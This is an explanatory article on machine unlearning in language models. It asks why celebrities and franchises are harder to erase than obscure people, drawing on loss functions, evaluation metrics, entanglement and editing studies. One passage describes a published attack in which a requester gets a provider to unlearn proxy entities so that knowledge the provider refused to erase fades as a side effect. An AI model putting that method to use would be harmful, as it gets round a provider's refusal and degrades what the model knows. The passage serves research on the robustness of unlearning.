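# Why famous people and franchises are harder to remove from AI models than obscure individuals

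## What does it mean to remove a person from a trained model?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model lose part of what it learned, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of the European right to have personal data erased, and researchers have since applied it to copyrighted works and dangerous knowledge. The target can be a single fact or everything a model holds about one person, place or work. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) calls removing everything about one such entity "entity-level unlearning".

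Requests of this kind vary widely in scale. A private individual might want a chatbot to stop giving out their home address, which may appear on a handful of web pages. A film studio might want its best-known superhero removed from a model altogether, and a head of state might want the same for themselves. Text about them is widespread, appearing in news reports, reviews, jokes, schoolbooks and other people's biographies. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) contrasted a person mentioned in one Wikipedia article with presidents, superheroes and pop stars, and asked of the famous group, "what does it even mean to forget them?" They were optimistic about removing people who appear in the training data only a few times.

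### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge quantity of text through the model. At each step, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them directly. If enough passages pair a person's name with a street, the weights change until the name makes the street a likely prediction.

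To watch this happen, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added 2,048 invented facts to pretraining text, including one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Without exposure to the facts, models answered multiple-choice questions about them at around chance level. With exposure, accuracy rose roughly logarithmically, so early repetitions added more than later ones. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with planted facts, which found that knowledge builds up through many small "micro-updates" that gradually decay unless the model sees the fact again.

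Celebrities are described in training data many times and in many different wordings, and the variety matters as well as the repetition. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that trained on the same sentence over and over often gave approximately correct answers that failed strict marking, so their lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than their strict ones. Training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact cut the gap to 3 or 4 points.

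A company can delete a customer's row from a database and leave the other rows alone, but a trained model has no comparable record of a person. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a specific piece of information can't be cleanly identified and deleted from a model, because the effect of each text is spread over weights that also serve other purposes. The clean alternative is to remove the relevant texts from the training data and train a new model. Researchers treat that retrained model as the ideal, but it is usually far too expensive to produce.

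For a famous subject, the ideal is also poorly defined. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. If a developer deleted every copyrighted image of the character it could find, photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes would remain. Also deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than anyone requested. A private person's address is much easier to search for, but even then retraining gives no absolute guarantee, because a model that has learned what phone numbers look like can still produce a particular deleted number.

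### Removal and suppression

From here on, removal means changing a model's weights so that they no longer hold the targeted knowledge and nobody can easily restore it. Suppression means stopping a model, or a product built on it, from expressing knowledge that may remain in the weights. A developer can suppress knowledge with an instruction placed before every conversation, refusal training, or a filter that checks answers before the user sees them.

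*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) defines ideal removal as making the mutual information between the weights and the erased data approach zero. Someone could then inspect the weights as closely as they liked and learn nothing about that data. Bogen and colleagues reserve "removal" for retraining without the data and for methods proven to come close to that. By their standard, most of what developers do to a finished generative model is suppression.

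Removal and suppression can look identical to a casual user, who asks for a person's address and does not get it in either case. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) rates suppression as a defence that holds under standard conditions against people who can only send prompts, though an adversarial prompt may still draw the knowledge out. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without any instruction or filter that suppresses the answer, since neither is part of the weights. Refusal training does change the weights, but further training may undo it, whereas removal is meant to leave nothing to recover.

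Removing information about a person from a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the model won't output it. If a user pastes a web page containing a person's address into the conversation, the model can repeat the address even if its weights hold no trace of it. A model can also infer something sensitive about one person from what it learned about similar people. Suppression has a different limitation, because a filter has to recognise whatever it blocks. A system that screens out Spiderman must contain some representation of Spiderman, and a system that blocks a list of addresses has to store those addresses.

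"Unlearning" here means any procedure applied to a trained model with the aim of removal, whether or not it succeeds. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorted methods by what their designers intended and concluded that the main family intended for removal mostly suppresses the material instead, so that the model still recognises it and answers badly when it appears. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

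### The standard objective and its variants

Most unlearning is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. The developer assembles a forget set, $D_f$, of texts or question-answer pairs to erase, and a retain set, $D_r$, on which the model should stay as good as before. Training then adjusts the weights, $\theta$, to lower a single number, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r)$$

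The forget term trains the model to erase the target, the retain term limits damage to its other knowledge, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $\lambda$ is too low, the model loses useful knowledge along with the target, but setting it too high may leave the target almost intact.

The methods differ chiefly in the forget term. Several of them start from the ordinary training loss, which is small when the model gives the right answer $a$ to a question $q$ a high probability:

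$$\ell(D, \theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,a) \in D} \log p_\theta(a \mid q)$$

**Gradient ascent** flips the sign on the forget set and uses no retain term:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -\ell(D_f, \theta)$$

Lowering this number makes the correct answers less probable. The idea is that training backwards should undo training forwards. The loss has no lower bound, however. Pushing an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.0009 takes its logarithm from about −0.1 to about −7, and the optimiser can keep lowering it long after the answer has stopped appearing. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) identifies this unbounded decrease as the cause of "catastrophic collapse", in which the model ends up producing gibberish.

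**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set as an anchor:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -\ell(D_f, \theta) + \lambda \, \ell(D_r, \theta)$$

**Negative preference optimization** (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as the remedy for collapse, compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \, \frac{1}{|D_f|} \sum_{(q,a) \in D_f} \log\left[1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(a \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

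This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient gives the same update as gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets. The multiplier is 1 at the start, when the two models agree. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier stops shrinking and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Developers usually add a retain term here too.

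The unlearning method pushes less hard against an answer as the answer's probability falls relative to its starting value. The push is therefore equally weak for a well-known answer that has fallen from 0.9 to 0.09 and an obscure one that has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001, even though the model still gives the well-known answer about one time in eleven.

Representation misdirection (RMU) targets the model's internal representations instead of its answers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes training that pushes the representations of forget-set text towards a random vector and keeps those of retain-set text close to the original. Refusal training teaches the model to replace the true answers in the forget set with "I don't know", which Maini and colleagues phrased in a hundred ways. Refusal training teaches a new response without directly trying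 to remove the old knowledge, so it is a form of suppression even when papers list it among unlearning methods.

### How researchers score the result

The most common score is ROUGE-L recall. It is the length of the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both the model's answer and the true answer, divided by the length of the true answer. If the true answer is "Clarice Starling", a reply of "Clarice Starling" scores 1, "Clarice Jones" scores 0.5 and "coffee" scores 0. After unlearning, the model should score low only on the forget set.

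ROUGE-L is a crude measure because it gives the same score, zero, to a nonsensical answer, a refusal and an admission of ignorance. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that, after unlearning, gave the capital of France as "LaBaguette". A model can also stop producing an answer while still assigning it a high probability, so many studies also report probabilities or multiple-choice accuracy.

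Maini and colleagues used a stricter test. They invented 200 authors, trained models on them, and checked statistically whether a model after unlearning differed from one never trained on the authors in the forget set. Running that comparison for a real celebrity would require retraining a large model, so Choi and colleagues dropped it.

To check what else the model has lost, researchers test it on material increasingly distant from the target. They start with the retain set, which is an easy test if the same material served as the anchor during unlearning. Neighbour probes are harder and cover facts about people, places and works closely linked to the target, which the model should still know. Borisiuk and colleagues choose neighbours that share a subject or an answer with the erased fact. After erasing the capital of France, for example, they would check other facts about France and other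 questions whose answer is Paris. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) follows the hyperlinks on the target's Wikipedia page, while Choi and colleagues require that the two pages link to each other and that both describe people. The most distant tests are general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. A model can keep its MMLU score and still have lost most of what it knew about the target's family and colleagues, since hardly any exam questions concern them.

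### Estimating popularity

Popularity here means how often a subject occurs in training text. Developers rarely publish that text, so most studies estimate popularity from Wikipedia page views. Borisiuk and colleagues ranked 11,600 facts by the average monthly views of the subject's page and took forget sets from the top and bottom of the ranking. Jin and colleagues started from a public ranking of famous people and kept the 200 with the most views. Choi and colleagues took 20 targets from Wikipedia's most popular pages. Only Borisiuk and colleagues can compare famous subjects with obscure ones, because the other two studies include no obscure subjects.

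In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) counted how often each fact appears in the training data of OLMo-7B, a model whose corpus is public. They searched the corpus for places where a fact's subject and answer occur within 200 tokens of each other. Page views measure readers' interest in the subject rather than in the particular fact, so by that measure even an obscure detail about a superstar counts as popular.

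A subject's popularity is a fairly good proxy for how firmly a model holds facts about it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. But *LMEnt* (2025), which followed a model through pretraining, found that frequency alone does not determine which facts it learns and forgets. When a fact appears in training and the different names a text uses for the same subject may also matter.

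### Resistance and collateral damage

The statement that famous subjects are harder to remove combines two claims. The first is that knowledge about them is more resistant, meaning that it fades less under a given amount of unlearning. Krishnan and colleagues hypothesised that frequent facts are more resistant because the model's "belief" in them is stronger. The second is that removing famous subjects causes more collateral damage, which is the loss of knowledge or ability outside the forget set. If so, erasing a head of state would damage the model's knowledge of ministers, treaties and rivals more than erasing a village doctor would damage its knowledge of anything else.

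A subject can be hard to erase, or erasing it can damage neighbouring concepts. Either can be true without the other, but an experiment's settings can make one look like the other. If a famous subject resists erasure, a researcher who stops early will report that the erasure failed and the neighbours are fine, while one who continues or lowers $\lambda$ may report that the erasure worked and the neighbours are gone. A fair comparison between a celebrity and an unknown person therefore has to measure damage at equal forgetting or forgetting at equal damage. It also has to account for how well the model knew each subject before erasure, because models usually know the unknown person less well.

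## Why would a famous subject be tied to so much else a model knows?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why famous subjects are hard to remove without damaging other knowledge. Training text repeats facts about them in many wordings, and it links them to many other subjects. The model may also represent them with some of the same internal structure it uses for those other subjects, which is called entanglement. Repetition would mainly make a subject harder to remove, shared structure would mainly make removal damage other knowledge, and links could do both. All three occur together in models trained on real text, so most experiments that try to separate them use invented facts or specially trained models.

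### Repetition in many wordings

A model trained on hundreds of wordings of a fact can often produce it from many different prompts. Suppose a forget set contains the question "Who wrote the Harry Potter books?" Unlearning makes "J. K. Rowling" a less likely answer to that question, but the model may still give the name when a user asks who invented Hogwarts. If a private person's address appeared on a single web page, fewer prompts are likely to produce it even before unlearning.

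*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's answer depends on particular words in the prompt by removing one word at a time and recording how far the answer's probability fell. When unlearning succeeded, the model had usually stopped relying on the words that used to lead it to the right answer. Adding a short instruction to focus on those words brought back between 31% and 54% of the apparently forgotten answers, depending on the dataset, without changing the weights. The researchers tried several combinations of key words for each question, so each answer had more than one chance to reappear. The result shows that a model can retain a fact after losing one route to it. The study didn't compare frequent facts with rare ones, so it doesn't show that famous facts have more routes.

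A model also doesn't necessarily store a separate copy of a fact for each wording. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (2025), Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues trained small models on invented facts in which every relation had five interchangeable names. They then changed a fact under one name and asked for it under another. The change carried over 95% of the time in a six-layer model, but only 17% of the time in a 24-layer model that had learned the same facts. Models trained on a more lifelike network of facts fell in between, at 72% to 77%. The number of wordings a forget set has to cover therefore depends on the model as well as the subject.

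Repetition can explain why a famous subject survives unlearning. It explains damage to other subjects only indirectly, because people tend to apply harsher unlearning when a subject is hard to remove, and that damages what the model knows about other subjects.

### Links to other subjects

To isolate the effect of links between subjects, Qiu, Shen and colleagues trained models on invented contracts between randomly named companies (*How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, 2024). Each contract had 20 short-answer questions. Company A had eight contracts, company B had seven, and company C had only one, with A. The researchers then erased from the models either the contract between A and B or the one between A and C.

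They combined forgetting and damage into one number, the deviation score:

$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

Here $F$ and $R$ are the shares of the correct answers' words that the model still produces on the forget set and the retain set. A perfect result has $F = 0$ and $R = 1$, which gives a score of 0. The well-connected contract scored worse in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. The gap was widest with gradient difference on Llama2-7B, where it scored 65.6 against 29.4.

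Nearly all of that gap came from resistance to erasure. The model still produced 65% of the answer words for the well-connected contract and 28% for the other, while its score on retained contracts was 94% in one case and 92% in the other. Repetition of the erased facts can't explain the difference, because the terms of each contract appeared equally often in training. But company B's name appeared more often than company C's, so repetition of names could explain part of it.

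A second test used groups of ten companies. In one group, nine contracts linked the companies in a chain, and in another, every pair had a contract, making 45. With gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, the deviation score rose from 43.0 in the chain to 57.6 in the fully connected group. Direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know", scored about 22 or 23 in both. With NPO, a closely related method, the score did not change on Llama2-7B but rose from 23.5 to 40.9 on Mistral-7B.

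Weak links had little effect. Qiu and colleagues gave some of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark friends, teachers and co-authors, replacing half the questions about each. The linked authors scored 1.9 to 5.9 points worse than the isolated ones, but they had already scored 1.8 to 4.7 points worse before the links were added. The researchers also put the names Goldman Sachs and William Shakespeare into the invented contracts and found Goldman Sachs harder to erase in 12 of 15 comparisons. They assumed Goldman Sachs was better connected because it returned 1.5 times as many web search results. This is weak evidence about fame because both names are extremely famous and the erased facts were fictional.

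It also matters whether a subject is linked to names that are themselves well connected. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how many well-connected names each contained. Before unlearning, models answered the higher-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After an unlearning method that trained the models to continue the target text with generic material, the correlation stayed positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing outputs on other text, it turned negative in all eight combinations of model and topic, at −0.14 to −0.25, meaning the models now tended to do worse on questions with more well-connected names.

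Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to weights that many of the erased facts share. Gradient ascent on the whole topic changes those weights repeatedly, so the facts that depend on them fade fastest. If so, links within a forget set make erasure easier, and only links to knowledge outside it cause damage. A fictional world has many links among its own characters, places and spells, while a politician is linked mostly to other real people whom the model should still know.

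However, the score measures the question rather than the stored fact. When the researchers rewrote low-scoring questions to name more characters or bills without changing the fact being asked about, correct answers rose from 11% to 69% under the generic-text method and fell from 13% to 4% under gradient ascent. Some of the correlation must therefore come from the clues in a question. Shah and colleagues infer that information about public figures is harder to remove than information about private individuals, but they tested no private individuals, and their gradient-ascent result suggests the opposite.

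### How a change to one subject reaches another

Links between subjects in the training text affect unlearning only if the model also connects those subjects internally. A linear associative memory, which is a simple model of one layer, shows how this could happen. It is a matrix, $W$, that turns a key vector $k$ into a value vector $v = Wk$. The key represents a subject, such as a politician's name, and the value represents what the model associates with it. The same matrix stores every key-value pair, so each of its entries contributes to many facts.

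Suppose an editor wants the key $k_e$ to produce a new value, $v_e$. If all keys have length 1, the smallest change to the matrix that achieves this is:

$$W' = W + \delta k_e^\top, \quad \text{where } \delta = v_e - Wk_e$$

This is a rank-one edit, because the added matrix is the product of a single column and a single row. The output for any other key, $k_j$, then changes by:

$$W'k_j - Wk_j = (k_e^\top k_j)\,\delta$$

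The quantity in brackets is the dot product of the two keys. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. When $\delta$ has size 1, the output for the other subject moves by the dot product.

If a celebrity's key has a dot product of 0.3 with the keys of 200 neighbours, an edit of size 1 to the celebrity moves each neighbour by 0.3, or 60 units in total. The same edit to an unknown person with only five such neighbours moves them by a total of 1.5 units.

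Each neighbour moves the same distance in both cases. If an answer changes only after a shift of 0.5, neither edit changes any answers. With a threshold of 0.2, one edit would cause 200 wrong answers and the other five. But removing a whole person takes many edits, and their effects on a neighbour can add up. Two edits that each move a neighbour by 0.3 in the same direction would together pass the threshold of 0.5.

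In gradient-based unlearning, a plain gradient step on one example also adds the product of a column and the row $k_e^\top$ to the layer's weights, so the same dot product determines how much the step affects other keys. Across the whole model, the corresponding quantity is the dot product of two facts' gradients, which determine how training on each fact would move the weights. A gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ on fact A raises the loss on fact B by roughly $\eta\, g_A^\top g_B$. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that the cosine similarity of two facts' gradients strongly indicates whether an edit to one will spread to the other.

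### What the covariance correction changes

The example assumes that the stored keys use every direction equally, which amounts to taking their covariance matrix, $C = KK^\top$, as the identity. Here $K$ is the matrix whose columns are the stored keys. Real editing methods such as ROME (rank-one model editing) correct for uneven use. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the share of an edit that reaches another key under this correction:

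$$p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}$$

The inverse of $C$ steers an edit away from directions that many stored keys rely on. For example, $k_e = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $k_j = (0.5, 0, 0.87)$ have a dot product of 0.3 and overlap only in the first direction. If the stored keys use that direction nine times as heavily as the other two, so that $C$ has 9, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, the spill falls from 0.3 to about 0.05. Two hundred such neighbours would then absorb about 10 units instead of 60. If the other two directions are the heavily used ones, the spill rises to about 0.7.

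This weakens the simple argument from the number of neighbours. If two hundred subjects all overlap with a celebrity along one direction, that direction is heavily used, and the correction protects them. The protection is limited, because a layer with a few thousand dimensions cannot keep a much larger number of facts perfectly separate. The model instead lets them overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Gradient ascent and NPO have no such correction and rely on the retain term to restore whatever the forget term disturbs.

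### Deleting single facts from a synthetic network

In *The Curse of Popularity*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of whether removing better-connected subjects causes more damage. They invented networks of 200 entities joined by 50 types of relation and wrote each fact as a three-word sentence. They then trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 or 24 layers on these sentences alone, until the models got about 99% of the facts right. Because the models had seen nothing else, the researchers knew exactly what each one had learned.

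In one network, every pair of entities had the same chance of a link, so most entities had a similar number of links. The other followed a power law, in which a few hubs have very many links and most entities have few. Real networks of people and places look more like the second. The researchers used ROME to delete one fact at a time by redirecting its subject to a special "deleted" entity. They measured damage as the resulting drop in accuracy across all the facts in the network.

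| Network | Layers | Correlation between number of links and damage | Mean damage (percentage points) | Largest damage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Uniform | 12 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Uniform | 24 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Power law | 6 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Power law | 12 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Power law | 24 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.13 |

In the power-law networks, deleting a fact about a hub did more damage than deleting one about an entity with few links. The low correlations in the uniform network are less informative because the number of links varied little there.

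The paper's title and abstract describe the side effects as catastrophic, but accuracy started at about 99% and fell by at most about 1.1 percentage points, with an average loss of under a tenth of a point. Takahashi and colleagues reply that a real model stores so much that losing even a small share would mean losing many facts. That may be true, but a 1.1-point loss in a network of 200 entities doesn't show that a real model would lose the same share.

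In the follow-up study from 2025, between 17% and 57% of the other facts about a subject kept their original answers after one fact about it was edited, compared with at least 99% of the facts that shared only the relation. A hub has more facts of its own, so an edit that breaks most of them lowers overall accuracy further, even if it leaves every other subject intact. This probably explains some of the damage in the original experiment, and so part of the correlation. Losing the rest of a person's facts is not a problem when the aim is to remove that person entirely.

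The linear memory explains this pattern. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) compared the keys for pairs of facts about the same subject in GPT-J and found cosine similarities close to 1. Editing methods of this type compute the key from the subject alone, so two facts about one person have almost the same key, and an edit to one changes the other almost as much.

### Overlap between different subjects

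Removing one subject damages its neighbours only if the subjects also overlap. Hu and colleagues measured the spill $p$ between 128 subjects in 11 language models, from a small GPT-2 to Llama2-13B, and found some overlap in every layer of every model. The spill was close to zero for most pairs and large for a few. Within a model family, subjects generally overlapped less in larger models.

One exception was the pair of the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Their spill was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models, so an edit there that made French Mayakovsky's native language should also make it Bukovsky's. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also overlapped almost completely. Hu and colleagues think such pairs are closely related in meaning, but the names also look alike, and an early layer may respond mainly to that resemblance. The study did not compare famous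 subjects with obscure ones.

Editing what a model knows about one entity can also distort its representations of many others. Nishi et al. (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, found this distortion in models trained on synthetic data, which also became worse at recalling facts and reasoning about them. They found supporting evidence in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could exploit overlap deliberately. Suppose the attacker wants a model to lose its knowledge of a medical term, but the provider would refuse to erase it. The attacker instead requests the removal of other entities, called proxies in the paper, whose representations overlap with the term's. The request looks legitimate, so the provider carries it out, and the model's knowledge of the medical term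 fades as a side effect.

To find proxies, they put every entity into the same set of questions and recorded the model's internal state at the entity's name in each layer. After a covariance correction like the one above, they counted two entities as overlapping if the cosine similarity between their states reached 0.9 in at least one layer. They then used gradient ascent or NPO to make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B unlearn the proxies. A separate language model scored answers about each entity from 0 to 1.

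Scores for the targets fell by 0.331 on average, even though no request had named them, while scores for unrelated entities fell by 0.082. When the researchers unlearned the same number of randomly chosen entities, target scores fell by only 0.052. The model may have forgotten the proxies more thoroughly than the random entities, which could explain part of the difference, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain without some role for overlap.

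The attack deliberately excludes what Li and colleagues call hub-like entities, whose internal representations overlap with those of almost everything else. They reason that removing such an entity would degrade the model broadly instead of damaging one target. If celebrities are hubs, removing one would probably harm much else the model knows. But representations can overlap without any obvious connection in meaning, so a person could be famous without being a hub. The exclusion is also a design choice, so it doesn't show what happens when a provider erases a hub.

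### Models trained with different degrees of entanglement

Studies that compare different erased subjects are hard to interpret because the subjects differ in many ways, any of which could cause the difference in damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead kept the erased material the same and varied the model.

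The researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia text. The target was biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they set aside the weights of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Biology articles could update only those weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the biology weights off so that the model learned to work without them. They used this method for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training in five of the models, and not at all in the sixth.

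The researchers checked that the treatment had worked by comparing the models' internal states on biology articles and other articles. By all three measures, the two sets of states moved apart as the treatment lengthened, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, the researchers compared articles on neighbouring topics, such as medicine and chemistry, with all other non-biology text. The states for these also moved apart, but a quarter to a third as much.

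They then erased biology from each model with three methods. The first was a weighted form of gradient ascent with a retain term. The second trained on retained text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting point. The third was RMU, which scrambles internal representations of the target. None of the methods used any information about the special weights. They made the comparison at equal forgetting, when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third.

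At that point, the most entangled model had lost about four times as much on retained text as the most disentangled models under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU. The damage under RMU was tiny for every model, so the difference there matters less in practice. Under the method that pushes weights away from their starting point, the most entangled model lost only about 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped. Losses in knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science followed the same order under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, though less clearly under RMU.

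This is the best causal evidence that entanglement increases collateral damage. All six models learned from the same articles and underwent the same unlearning procedures, so neither subject nor method can explain the difference. The models were also compared at equal forgetting, so the entangled ones were not damaged more just because they forgot more.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training changed more than entanglement. It also concentrated biology knowledge in a known part of the network, which might itself make that knowledge easier to remove.

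The experiment also targeted a topic, biology, rather than a person. About 140 million tokens of the training text were about biology, most of them in articles that a classifier could label. Facts about a celebrity are fewer and scattered through articles about other people and events. The experiment shows that more entanglement leads to more damage, but not whether famous people are more entangled than obscure ones. Testing that would require repeating the graded training with individual people as targets, matched for how well the model has learned facts about them.

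### Ordinary words

Unlearning can also damage a model through words unrelated to the target. Zhang, Qian and colleagues give the example "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", a question about the French teacher murdered in 2020. Only the name and "killed" are specific to the case. When the forget set is running text, the loss covers every token, including words like "when", "did" and "get". When it contains question-answer pairs, the loss may cover only the answer, but each update still changes how the model processes the question.

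Zhang, Qian and colleagues found that in models that had collapsed into gibberish, the words in a prompt no longer influenced the output. They conclude that penalising all tokens indiscriminately causes the collapse. The observation fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because excessive training could disable a model in other ways. A direct test would compare ordinary unlearning with a version that spares common words.

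*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which unlearning most affected questions with the same sentence pattern as the target. Erasing the answer to "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", about a Renaissance historian, can affect the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?", although the two men have almost nothing in common. A test that checks only Varchi's contemporaries would not detect this damage.

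In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how quickly damage fades with distance from the erased text. They built 100 forget sets from Wikipedia, each with 50 passages on one of ten broad topics. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 percentage points for the erased passages, 3.6 points for other passages on the same topic and 2.9 points for different topics. Different topics lost nearly as much as the same topic, which suggests that much of the harm was general rather than spread through links between subjects. Gradient ascent had no retain term here to limit that harm.

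A celebrity is harder to remove than an unknown person because removing them requires more unlearning. A private individual's forget set may contain a few sentences, while a celebrity's might contain thousands of passages, each of which penalises common words again. Those words appear in text about everyone, so they do not by themselves make the celebrity harder to remove. A researcher can control for the amount of unlearning by using the same number of passages and training steps for both people, though the celebrity may then remain largely unerased.

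## Are well-known facts harder to erase, and does erasing them do more damage?

Three studies directly compare unlearning of well-known and little-known facts, and all three conclude that well-known facts are harder to erase. Their measurements support this fairly well for facts a model learned in pretraining. But when researchers taught a model the facts shortly before erasing them, the well-known ones were often erased faster. The evidence that erasing well-known facts does more damage is weaker and depends heavily on how the comparison is made.

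### Biographies repeated ten times

To test repetition on its own, Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They wrote biographies of everyone, along with 60,000 questions and answers. A sixth of the people had ten times as many biographies as the rest, worded differently but containing the same facts. They trained four small GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on all the biographies and on the questions about half of the people. They set aside the questions about the repeated group and an equally large unrepeated group for testing and unlearning.

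The models learned the repeated people sooner, but by the end of training they answered about 80% of the questions about each group correctly. They therefore knew both groups about equally well before the erasing began, which is rarely the case with real celebrities and unknown people. The repeated people also had no more links to anyone else than the others did, whereas popularity in Takahashi and colleagues' synthetic networks meant having more links.

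The forget set consisted only of questions and answers. After unlearning, the smallest model scored below 20% on questions about where people in either group worked. When the researchers gave it the opening of a biography and had it fill in the employer, it scored about 20 percentage points higher for the repeated people than for the other group. Testing with questions alone would have made the two erasures look equally successful.

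The gap also appeared with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the original model. There was no gap with refusal training, because accuracy at completing biographies never fell below 98% for either group. The model learned to answer questions with "I don't know" but lost almost none of its knowledge.

This is good evidence that repetition makes a fact harder to erase, but it is little evidence of whether erasing such facts does more damage. Scores fell by about 25% on questions about people outside the forget set and by about 10% on completing their biographies, but Krishnan and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether erasing the repeated group caused more of this damage.

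### Real facts counted in a training corpus

The same researchers then used OLMo-7B, for which they could count how often a fact's subject and answer appeared close together in the training text. They collected questions about capitals, questions about who wrote certain books, and a mixed set based on Wikipedia. They divided each collection into three equal groups by this count, erased 100 facts from either the top or the bottom group, and used the middle group as the retain set. The median count in the top group was at least 100 times that in the bottom group.

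Su and colleagues erased facts from OLMo without first fine-tuning the model on them. They call this direct unlearning and consider it closer to real deployment than fine-tuning first. A celebrity who asks a company to remove them from its chatbot, for example, is asking for direct unlearning.

Krishnan and colleagues compared frequent and rare facts at the point where erasing them had caused the same loss of other abilities. OLMo usually still answered more reworded questions about the frequent facts. Where those answers had faded as much as the answers about rare facts, OLMo still scored at least 99% when judging whether the frequent facts were true or false. Overall, rare facts faded further on both tests.

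The scores for the erased facts are relative to each group's starting accuracy. This is a sensible way to measure how much knowledge survives, but it can exaggerate the difference between the groups because the same absolute loss looks larger for rare facts. For example, if a model answers 90% of the frequent questions and 40% of the rare ones, and loses 20 percentage points on each, it has lost 22% of its frequent knowledge and half of its rare knowledge.

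Whether two models count as equally damaged also depends on which abilities a researcher tests. OLMo became worse at answering questions without examples in the prompt, but its scores on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag did not fall. Matching two models on those benchmarks would therefore not have ensured that they matched on question answering.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, stopped at equal forgetting instead and counted how many updates each text needed to get there. They also proposed a way to predict the number, which they call memory removal difficulty (MRD). It measures how much a text's probability changes when small random noise $\delta$ is added to the weights:

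$$\text{MRD}(x) = \left|\mathbb{E}_{\delta} \sum_{t} \frac{\log p_t(\theta) - \log p_t(\theta+\delta)}{\log p_t(\theta)}\right|$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the text's $t$-th token. Despite the name, a low value means that the text is hard to unlearn, because its probability barely changes when the weights change. In ten randomly chosen samples from each of two datasets, the measure agreed with the number of updates needed. Texts that occurred more often than average had lower values, so they should need more updates. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared frequent and infrequent texts on the measure and not on the number of updates. The frequency test also used TOFU's invented authors, whom the model had learned through fine-tuning.

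### Popular and rare facts in Llama and Gemma

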